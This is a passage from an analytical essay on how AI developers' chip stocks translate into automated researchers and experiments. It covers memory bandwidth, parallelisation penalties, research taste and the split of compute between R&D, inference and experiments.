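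The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. Its memory bandwidth, however, is 4.8 TB/s, only 1.2 times the H20's. A developer that replaced its H20s with H200s would gain far more capacity for training than for running long-context copies.

US export rules now cover more than arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips below both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 6,500 GB/s on memory bandwidth. Applicants must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with it.

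### Where H100-equivalents mislead

The choice of measure matters much less for the chips that the largest developers mostly use. Yuan and Long list how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The number is 591 for the H100, 584 for Nvidia's newer B200, 626 for Google's TPU v7 and 412 for the H200. Converting a fleet of these chips into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed could misstate its bandwidth by up to about 40%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens equal an hour of a researcher's work.

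The number format can matter more. Chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B300, support 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100 and H200 support nothing below 8 bits. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster of H200s provides about 70% as much arithmetic per dollar as a cluster of B300s if both use 8 bits, but only about 20% as much if the B300s use 4 bits. The two chips have similar bandwidth per dollar whichever format the B300s use.

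The gap between the measures also grows over time. Epoch finds that the world's AI arithmetic grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold. If both trends continue for two years, a count in H100-equivalents would miss a further 45% growth in bandwidth.

Counting in H100s fails completely for specialised inference chips. Some of them replace ordinary memory with SRAM, which is very fast and sits on the chip itself but takes up a lot of space. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, equals about 126 H100s by arithmetic and about 6,300 by bandwidth, using Dean's figure of 21,000 TB/s. But its 44 GB of memory is only about half that of one H100. Yuan and Long calculate that storing DeepSeek-R1 takes nine WSE-3s, not counting any caches.

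Such chips are good for running a few copies very fast. OpenAI has offered a coding model on Cerebras hardware at 1,000 tokens per second, according to mlechner in *The Economics of LLM Inference*. The chips are bad for running many copies with long contexts, since one wafer would have room for only one 25 GB cache from Dean's calculation, with no room left for the model.

A developer can also combine the two kinds of chip, using GPUs for prefill and bandwidth-heavy chips for decode. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a watt used for bandwidth during decode produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. The number of copies a mixed stock can run depends on the balance between the two kinds of chip, which a single total doesn't show.

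The memory shortage of 2026 makes bandwidth and capacity harder to buy. GPUs get their bandwidth from *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Yuan and Long report that this memory and the packaging that attaches it are sold out into 2026–27. Since a GPU can't work without this memory, the shortage limits experiments as well as copies. Developers can partly offset the shortage with software, by compressing caches and storing parameters in fewer bits, so the number of copies may grow faster than the supply of memory.

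Yuan and Long propose avoiding the shortage with a commercial inference chip that uses ordinary memory. Their paper argues for this product, but even by their figures the chip costs about $12 per million tokens, compared with $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs. A large laboratory would have little reason to use the chip unless it could get no more GPUs.

### Bandwidth for copies, arithmetic for experiments

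Total memory bandwidth is the best single measure for estimating the number of researcher copies, as Dean assumed. Research agents write long chains of text and have long contexts, and both tend to make bandwidth the limit. The estimate still needs to be checked, because the caches also have to fit in memory and the arithmetic must not exceed what the chips can do. Arithmetic is more likely to be the limit when the copies read a lot of new text or use heavily compressed caches.

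For experiments, arithmetic speed is usually the better measure. Training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads a parameter. Larger experiments also need fast links between chips, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia's links are over ten times faster than the standard ones on Huawei's Ascend 910C, so arithmetic speed alone would overstate what a large cluster of Huawei's chips can do.

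By these measures, a developer with 100,000 H20s could run at least as many long-context researchers as one with 100,000 H100s, but would have less than a sixth as much arithmetic capacity for their experiments. The difference would be smaller for experiments in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for reasoning models, because the model generates its attempts through decode, so bandwidth can limit these experiments too.

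## A few better researchers or many weaker ones

A developer with a fixed amount of inference compute has to choose what kind of researchers to run on it. It can spend the chips on:

- a larger model, which needs more computation per token but should do better work
- longer reasoning before each step, which uses more tokens per decision
- faster copies, which usually lower the chips' total output
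- more copies

Comparing chips with headcount assumes that extra compute normally goes to running more automated researchers. The value of doing this depends on how much one more researcher adds to a laboratory that already has thousands.

### The parallelisation penalty

A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only if the laboratory can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine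 the results.

Forecasting models usually represent the loss from working in parallel with an exponent λ between 0 and 1, so that N researchers working at once do the work of N^λ. At λ = 1 there is no loss. At λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers do the work of ten, and a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding. It applies the same penalty to people and AI systems, although their actual penalties could differ a lot. Copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any onboarding, which should reduce the loss, but they are also more likely than people to have the same idea, which could increase it.

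A faster researcher avoids the penalty, because one researcher working ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Dean's groups of four chips, for example, run about a sixth as many copies at five times the speed. At λ = 0.5, those copies would do about twice as much work, even though they produce slightly fewer tokens. This assumes that they don't spend the saved time waiting for experiments.

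Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can be right, because with a fixed λ a laboratory could reach any speed it liked by adding enough researchers. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He therefore proposes that a laboratory's methods for dividing, coordinating and merging work set a ceiling on how many researchers it can use at any moment, and that researchers beyond the ceiling add nothing. Better methods raise the ceiling, and he mentions Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a great deal in one step, but not to remove it.

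### The break-even

Suppose a better model needs ten times as much compute per copy, so the same chips can run either 100,000 copies of the weaker model or 10,000 of the better one. If one weaker copy does one unit of work, then at λ = 0.5, 100,000 of them do √100,000, or about 316 units. If one better copy does q units, 10,000 of them do q × √10,000, or 100q units. The better copies therefore do more work in total if q is above about 3.2.

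In general, if the better model costs c times as much per copy, q has to exceed c^λ:

| λ | Better copy costs 3 times as much | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 40 |

The more the researchers duplicate each other's work, the smaller the advantage the better model needs to be worth using. At λ = 0.3, it only has to do twice the work of the weaker model to justify ten times the compute, while at λ = 0.8 it has to do more than six times as much.

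By the same formula, a copy that does q times the work of a weaker one can replace q^(1/λ) weaker copies working in parallel. A copy that does 3.16 times the work, for example, can replace about 46 weaker copies at λ = 0.3, ten at λ = 0.5, and four at λ = 0.8.

Trammell's ceiling would strengthen the case for better researchers over more of them. If a laboratory can coordinate only 10,000 researchers, 100,000 weaker copies achieve no more than 10,000 would. In that case, 10,000 copies of a better model would achieve more, however small its advantage. Developers with the most chips are the most likely to reach such a ceiling, so they have the most reason to use their chips for better or faster copies.

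The calculation assumes that better models need more compute to run. This is usually true when a developer chooses between a small and a large model of the same generation, but a newer model can be better than an older one and need less compute.

### Research taste

The break-even also assumes that some number of weaker researchers can always replace a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model could match a strong one.

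In Tadepalli's model, as in Davidson's 2023 report, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit under Tadepalli's central assumptions is 62 times what the human staff could produce alone. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability increases the number of tasks it can do.

Tadepalli still thinks numbers matter, because a longer list of tasks with no extra AI labour just spreads the same chips more thinly. In 80% of his simulations, growth in AI labour limited self-sustaining acceleration more than growth in the range of tasks did. He also lets quality and quantity trade off *within* each task, where outstanding work at a high cost counts the same as adequate work at a low cost. He acknowledges that his objection to the standard model applies here too, but finds the assumption easier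 to accept for a single task. It isn't much easier to accept for some tasks, such as deciding what the laboratory should study next, where the students have the same trouble replacing Radford as before.

The choice between a few better researchers and many weaker ones depends on research taste, which the AI Futures Project defines as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines it more broadly as the intuition and judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. Researchers with better taste get more out of each experiment. Extra copies with the same taste mostly produce more proposals, which the laboratory may not have the chips to test. In the AI Futures Model, taste therefore multiplies the value of all the experiments a developer runs, and the parallelisation penalty does not reduce this multiplier.

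The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher at an AI company. If taste could be exchanged for headcount at the rate above, one such researcher would be worth about 14 median researchers at λ = 0.5, 78 at λ = 0.3 and 5 at λ = 0.8.

The survey behind the 3.7 figure had 12 respondents, and the people who built the model warn against putting much weight on it. Even a larger survey could only collect opinions about how much better the best researchers are. The model also simply averages taste across a company's researchers, which probably undervalues the few who choose directions for everyone else. An automated laboratory wouldn't have this problem, since every copy could have the taste of the best system.

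The figure is even less reliable above the human range. Each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the model extends this pattern to AI systems. One of its milestones is an AI researcher twice as far above the top human as the top human is above the median. Such a system would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, before applying the model's limits on taste. Nobody has data on whether research ideas that much better than the median researcher's exist.

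Davidson's more recent model, built with Tom Houlden, instead converts every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of parallel researchers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than taste. Davidson accepts much of this criticism. He expects most of the acceleration to come from smarter systems, and he agrees that perhaps no number of average researchers could match one super-genius. He defends the conversion by building it up in small steps. Suppose that raising researchers' skill by one standard deviation is worth tripling their number, and that tripling speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, a system that speeds up research tenfold counts as more than 500 parallel researchers.

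Davidson admits that this assumes, unrealistically, that quality converts into copies and that more copies keep helping without limit. He hopes the errors roughly cancel, which they would if gains in quality keep helping at a constant rate. That rate is uncertain. His parameters imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast, but his check against other estimates gave only 2.2 times.

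The two errors can cancel only when the extra "copies" in Davidson's model stand for smarter systems. If two developers run the same AI system and one has more chips, its extra copies are literal copies, and Davidson calls the assumption of unlimited returns extremely unrealistic in that case. His model is therefore better suited to forecasting one developer's acceleration than to comparing two developers with different numbers of chips.

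### Cloned colleagues or repeated attempts

People who count AI copies as staff often imagine a machine that duplicates one of a laboratory's best engineers. The duplicates would all start with the same ideas and experience, but each could work on a different problem and learn different things from it. If the laboratory hired the same number of people instead, it would be drawing on a limited pool of talent, and each new engineer would be a little worse than the last. On this view, research effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

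Critics reply that this might be true of the first few duplicates, but a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would share that person's blind spots. They also think the comparison with colleagues doesn't fit language models. Asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't make the best idea five times as good, and steady gains in benchmark scores tend to require exponential increases in compute. Supporters answer that benchmark scores show what happens when an AI puts more effort into one task, while copies of a researcher would work on many tasks.

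This last point is weaker than it seems because it assumes that the laboratory has enough different tasks worth doing. Copies of a model are like colleagues when someone has divided the work well, as with a hundred separate bugs to fix, but more like repeated attempts when they are all stuck on the same problem. Research has plenty of both situations, and the second probably becomes more common as copies finish the work that is easy to divide.

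Trammell agrees with the critics about today's systems. Even if every running instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he doesn't think this limitation is permanent, because developers can modify a neural network far more easily than a human brain. Investment in training copies differently could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

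### What happens when a model tries many times

Some of this is open to experiment, and programming is the easiest place to start because a computer can check the answers. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared three ways of spending $2 on each of 216 competitive programming problems:

1. asking a model for a complete solution again and again, with no memory of earlier attempts
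2. running one agent that could write, run and debug its code
3. running three independent agents with a third of the money each

The repeated single answers solved the most problems at every budget, for every model and difficulty level. The agents failed most often because they couldn't find an efficient algorithm. Some also kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work.

According to the paper, a developer with a large budget should choose the method with the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c, where c is the cost of an attempt in dollars and p is its probability of success. Suppose a strong model solves a problem half the time for $1 and a weak one costs 10 cents per attempt. The weak model is the better choice if it succeeds more than about 6.7% of the time. Ten weak attempts, which also cost $1 in total, solve the problem 65% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success,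 but only 40% of the time if each has a 5% chance.

This is more favourable to low-compute attempts than research would be. Each comparison in the experiment used the same model throughout, so it shows that many short attempts can beat one long one, but it doesn't show that a weak model can beat a strong one. The rule also assumes that attempts are independent and that something can recognise a correct answer. The programming contest's judge does this with almost no compute, but in research, checking which of a hundred ideas is right can take a hundred experiments.

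Repeated attempts at harder coding tasks are far from independent, because some problems are beyond the model. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses an older data set in which an agent built on the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 tried to fix real faults in open-source software, with 250 runs per fault. A single run succeeded 14.4% of the time. If every fault had the same chance of being fixed on each run, ten runs would have fixed 79% of them. But some faults were easy for the model and others nearly impossible, so the share of faults left unfixed fell only in proportion to the number of runs raised to the power −0.12. If this held from the first run, ten runs would fix about 35% of the faults and 250 runs about 56%. Halving the unfixed share would take more than 300 times as many runs.

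The same paper proposes a method that spreads attempts over many problems and drops each one once it is solved. The number of problems solved then grows in proportion to the money spent, however hard the hardest ones are. So the same model, on the same kind of task, gives steady returns when it can move on to new problems and poor returns when it has to keep retrying the ones it hasn't solved. A laboratory's returns from running more copies therefore depend on whether it can work around the problems its model can't solve.

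*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the closest test on AI research itself, measures taste directly. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder carried out the experiments for everyone. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Taste was measured by how little experiment time a participant needed to reach a given score, compared with the best human expert on that problem. A model with a taste of 2 needs half as much time as the expert.

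The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Weaker models gained less from the time they had. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their solution after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models often just adjusted the settings of their first solution, and more copies of such a model would mostly adjust the same settings.

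Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether longer reasoning can make up for a weaker model. While an experiment was running, they kept Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. The model started predicting numerical results in advance, setting conditions for abandoning an experiment and searching the literature more widely. Its taste rose by a factor of 1.38, for 53% more total cost. Spending the same extra money on 53% more copies would get 24% more work done at λ = 0.5 and 41% more at λ = 0.8, so longer reasoning looks at least competitive with extra copies. But the interval on the factor of 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so taste may not have risen at all. The extra reasoning brought Opus 5.0 close enough to Opus 5.5 that the test couldn't detect a difference, but running Opus 5.0 this way cost 42% more than using Opus 5.5.

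These problems are easier than much of the research at a leading laboratory, since each has a clear score and fits on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the taste of both models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 solutions by AI systems and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either. The test therefore compares competent experimenters with each other, and gives little evidence about how many of them it would take to replace someone like Radford.

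Trammell suggests testing the parallelisation penalty directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show at what group size agents start to repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Nobody has yet run this test at scale, so any value of λ for automated researchers is a guess.

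A developer can use more than one kind of AI researcher. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 achieved its score by directing a coder that ran on the older Opus 4.8, so a laboratory could use its best model to choose the experiments and cheaper ones to carry them out. Little published evidence shows how much this saves. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), which studies how to divide coding work between models, says that earlier research on coding agents focused on accuracy and treated inference cost as an afterthought.

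### What this means for a follower

A follower with fewer chips but an equally good model is less far behind in research work than in chips. With half as many copies as the leader, its researchers do 81% as much work at λ = 0.3, 71% at λ = 0.5 and 57% at λ = 0.8. With a tenth as many, they do 50%, 32% and 16%. The follower can limit the loss by reducing the number of copies before it reduces their speed or the quality of the model. If both developers have more copies than they can coordinate, having fewer copies doesn't put the follower behind. Its smaller budget for experiments is a separate disadvantage, but its researchers have the same taste as the leader's and learn as much from each experiment.

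A follower with a weaker model is in a worse position. If each of the leader's copies does twice as much work as each of the follower's, the follower needs four times as many copies to keep up at λ = 0.5, ten times as many at λ = 0.3 and 2.4 times as many at λ = 0.8. It might be able to afford some of these numbers if its model is cheaper to run. But the calculation assumes that more copies can make up for weaker ones, and they probably can't if the difference is in taste. *TasteVal* put Opus 4.8 at 0.84 and Opus 5.5 at 2.3. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a developer with the older model would need about 2.7 times as much experiment time to get the same result, even if it ran a million copies. Longer reasoning might close part of the gap, but the follower would have to use some of its chips for that, while the leader could use its own for something else.

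## How chips are divided between researchers and experiments

Since researcher copies and experiments run on the same chips, an automated laboratory has to decide how many to use for each. The best split depends on how much an extra experiment adds to progress compared with an extra researcher.

### What experiments are for

Laboratories need experiments because researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change, such as a new layer design or a different mix of training text, will help. A test on a full-size model would take about as much compute as the training run it is meant to improve, so researchers test on smaller models and extrapolate.

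To do this, researchers train models of several sizes with both the old method and the new one, and plot the results against the compute used. The points often lie close to a smooth curve, called a *scaling law*, which they extend to the size of the model they plan to build.

Suppose the planned training run will take 10,000 units of compute, and the researchers test a new method in runs of 1, 10 and 100 units. The new method matches the old one with 50% of the compute in the smallest run, 60% in the next and 72% in the largest. The percentage grows by a fifth with each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, the new method would need about 104% of the old one's compute at 10,000 units, even though it needed less at every size tested. The three test runs together use about 1% as much compute as the planned run. A fourth test, at 1,000 units, would show whether the trend continues,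 but it would take nine times as much compute as the first three combined.

Small tests can also make a laboratory reject a good method. A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Because of these failures, laboratories run *near-frontier experiments*, which are large enough, relative to the biggest current training run, for their results to hold at that scale. These experiments need more compute as the biggest run grows, so a laboratory whose stock of chips grows more slowly than its training runs can do fewer of them each year. Choosing the smallest experiment that can still be trusted is itself a research problem. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling that works on it, according to Air Street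 Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. The copies would have the same skills as the people they replaced but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

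Each researcher then estimated how quickly the company would make progress that would otherwise take several years:

| Researcher | Speed-up over 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Speed-up over longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 2.5 times over 10 years, 3 times over 30 |
| 2 | 3.3 times | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 times over 60 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times over 10 years |
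| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times over 10 years |

Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more researchers would not speed things up enormously.

Researchers disagreed about how much more they could do with the same chips. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another estimated a tenfold speed-up. Their estimates of the speed-up to a whole project from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

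Small experiments would gain the most from automation, because most of their cost is paying people to write code. Large experiments would gain less, since teams usually find the bugs in smaller versions first. Automated researchers might therefore run far more small tests without making near-frontier experiments much cheaper. Some other work needs little compute. One researcher said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular purpose) more than a shortage of chips does.

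Forethought found the five researchers through its own professional networks and says that their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also gave their answers before reasoning models changed how laboratories use compute. They have had to wait for chips themselves, so their agreement about the main obstacle is worth taking seriously. But none of them had seen a 900-fold increase in labour, and their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of 13. Because the copies had their own chips, none of the five had to say how many experiments they would give up to run more copies.

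### How developers use their chips

Estimates of how much of its compute OpenAI used for experiments in 2024 range from 4% to about two thirds:

| Basis of the estimate | Share of OpenAI's 2024 compute |
|---|---|
| Dean's category "research experiments" | 4% |
| Reported research spending, $1 billion of $5.8 billion | 17% |
| The same, with Epoch AI's correction for accounting | 29% |
| All research and development except the final training of released models | 66% |

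Dean's figure is a guess, equal to an average of 10,000 H100s out of 250,000. The second row comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, they put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which gives the often-quoted 1:3 ratio of research to training. But the accounts spread the cost of research over several years. If they spread it over two, as Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and the ratio would be 2:3.

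Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI divides its spending between research and training, so it combines them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separately estimates that the final training runs of released models cost 9.6% of this total, or about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text written by models) and models that OpenAI never released.

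Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an experiment. A trial run at a tenth of full size, for example, could count as an experiment or as training. Dean assigns 65% of OpenAI's compute to R&D, close to the 74% that Epoch AI's figures imply, but he counts training runs (40%) and synthetic data (20%) separately from experiments. He describes two large training jobs that would each use 100,000 H100s, one for four months and the other for two and a half, and together they account for only 54% of the chips he assigns to training. The remaining training chips make up 18% of OpenAI's compute. If they went to trial runs and abandoned models, experiments in this broad sense would take up 22% of the compute instead of 4%.

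The estimates also measure different things. A dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than one spent on final training runs, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix bugs. All the spending figures rely on a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Even so, 4% looks too low for experiments in general, while 66% is too high because it includes synthetic data and whole models.

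The pattern holds for two smaller Chinese developers that published their R&D spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up 22.6% of R&D spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They expected both shares to be higher than OpenAI's, because followers can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's share seems to fit that expectation, but the evidence is weak because the share would be about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

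AI companies must divide their chips between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending that year went to Microsoft, while OpenAI's total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If the payments to Microsoft were mostly for chips, R&D may have taken somewhat more than half. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60:40 split. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that in the first half of 2026, the company used at most 27% of its compute spending to serve paying customers and at least 66% for training, research and internal use.

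These figures don't show how much compute goes to agents working inside the company, but an amended version of the filing gives a hint. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs (excluding stock) in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The chips cost much less than those prices suggest, since Anthropic spends only about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. The total also includes use by sales and operations staff.

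The number of agents gives another rough estimate of the share of chips they use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August. If each needs one H100-equivalent, as in the worked example for OpenAI, they would occupy about 2.5% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the chips it had by August. Dean forecast 4% for 2026. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, and agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs.

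Anthropic found that safety used 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Ghaffary gives a range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. Dean forecast that 3% of internal work would go to alignment in 2026, though safety and alignment may not cover the same activities.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how developers allocate compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, with each company logging the chip-hours and purpose of every job. Their log labels R&D and internal inference separately, so it would show how many chips run agents inside a company. It would need another label to separate experiments from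 final training runs.

### The best split in a simple model

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* describes how the leading company might divide its chips as it automates research. He calls it a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
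| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average stock (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The stock of chips grows so much that the number used for experiments increases from 10,000 to more than 5 million. Dean keeps the share used to run researchers at 6% because he thinks a higher share would give the company plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments.

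To see what this judgment implies, suppose research output is E^a × L^b, where E is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly output depends on each. If a is 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in experiment compute raises output by about 0.5%. All research labour comes from AI copies, so L is proportional to the number of chips that run them.

Let s be the share of research chips used for experiments. The rest, 1 − s, run researchers, so output is proportional to s^a × (1 − s)^b. Moving one more percentage point of the chips to experiments has two effects:

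- more experiments raise output by about a/s percent
- fewer researchers lower it by about b/(1 − s) percent

At the best split the two effects cancel, so a/s = b/(1 − s), which gives s = a/(a + b). The best split does not depend on the size of the stock.

In late 2027, Dean's fictional company uses 35% of its chips for experiments and 6% for running researchers, so experiments get 35/41, or about 85%, of the research chips. If the company has chosen the best split, a is almost six times b, and a 1% increase in experiments contributes almost six times as much as a 1% increase in research labour.

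Part of this difference comes from the parallelisation penalty. Suppose that a and b would both be 0.5 if researchers could work in parallel without loss, so that experiments should get half the chips. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of copies multiplies their effective work by only 1.4, which reduces b to 0.25 and raises the share of chips that experiments should get to two thirds.

Forethought's interviews give a rough check on the exponents. In the interview scenario, labour grows 900-fold while experiment compute stays on its normal path, so the speed-up should equal 900^b. A twofold speed-up implies that b is 0.10, and a 20-fold speed-up implies 0.44. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, a and b add up to 1, and experiments should get between 56% and 90% of the research chips. Dean's 85% corresponds to a 2.7-fold speed-up, near the low end of the researchers' estimates. The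 check counts 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, as 900 units of labour, though making copies faster incurs a smaller parallelisation penalty than adding more of them.

A developer doesn't need to know the exponents precisely. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.15, giving experiments 70% or 95% of the research chips instead of 85% reduces output by only 6% or 7%. Dividing the chips equally would reduce it by 24%.

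### Why the researchers' share can fall

In the formula, the best split of chips between researchers and experiments stays the same as models become more efficient. If each copy needs a fifth as many chips, output rises by a factor of 5^b at any split, so the same split is still best. The developer uses all the chips saved to run more copies.

If extra researchers soon run out of useful work, the share of research chips that run researchers falls as researchers take less compute to run. In the extreme case, each researcher needs a fixed amount of experiment compute, and more researchers add nothing without more experiments. In Dean's proportions, 6 chips run researchers for every 35 that run their experiments. If running each researcher took a fifth as much compute, the same number would need only 1.2 chips. Their share would fall from 15% to about 3%, and the developer could use the freed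 chips to run more researchers and more experiments.

Dean's forecast is between these two cases. In it, the company's best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027. The company uses some of this efficiency gain to run more and faster researchers, going from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second to 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. But the researchers' share of the research chips falls from 30% to 15%, because the number of chips used for experiments grows faster. With fixed exponents this share would not change, so Dean must expect extra researchers to become less valuable relative to extra experiments. Whether he is right depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

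More efficient training can also reduce the compute that experiments need, but laboratories tend to use such gains to train better models instead of using less compute. As long as the biggest training runs don't shrink, near-frontier experiments won't either.

### Chips that serve customers

Only the chips left over after training and serving customers are divided between researchers and experiments. A developer with a million chips that uses 50% of them to serve customers and 30% for training runs and synthetic data has 200,000 left for research. At Dean's late-2027 ratio, about 30,000 of those run researchers. If the developer stopped serving customers and used those chips for research instead, it could run three and a half times as many researchers and experiments.

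A developer that drops its customers would also lose the income that pays for chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and Tom's Hardware puts the company's contracts for future chips at roughly $800 billion. Without customers, a developer has a larger research workforce now, but it may be unable to pay for next year's chips unless investors cover the cost. In Dean's forecast, the company avoids this choice because its stock of chips grows so fast. The share of chips serving customers falls from 33% to 13% between 2024 and late 2027, while the number serving them rises from about 80,000 to 2 million.

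Two developers' total chip stocks can be a poor guide to the relative sizes of their research workforces, because the developers may use different shares of their chips for R&D. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more chips than Anthropic by Epoch AI's central estimates. If OpenAI used half of its chips for R&D and Anthropic used 60%, as their spending that year suggests, it had only about 22% more chips for R&D than Anthropic.

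## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

Under the formula that gave the best split of chips, E^a × L^b, output keeps growing with L however large L gets. A laboratory with a single chip for experiments could therefore do research at any speed if it had enough researchers, which is implausible. A more general formula allows for the possibility that extra researchers eventually stop helping.

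### The production function

The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function works like an average of experiment compute and research labour. A parameter called ρ controls how far the scarcer input pulls the average down. If ρ is 1, the two inputs simply add up, and a laboratory could replace all its experiments with more researchers. As ρ falls, a shortage of either input does more harm. At very low values, output depends only on the scarcer input, so researchers without experiments add nothing. As a formula:

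output = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

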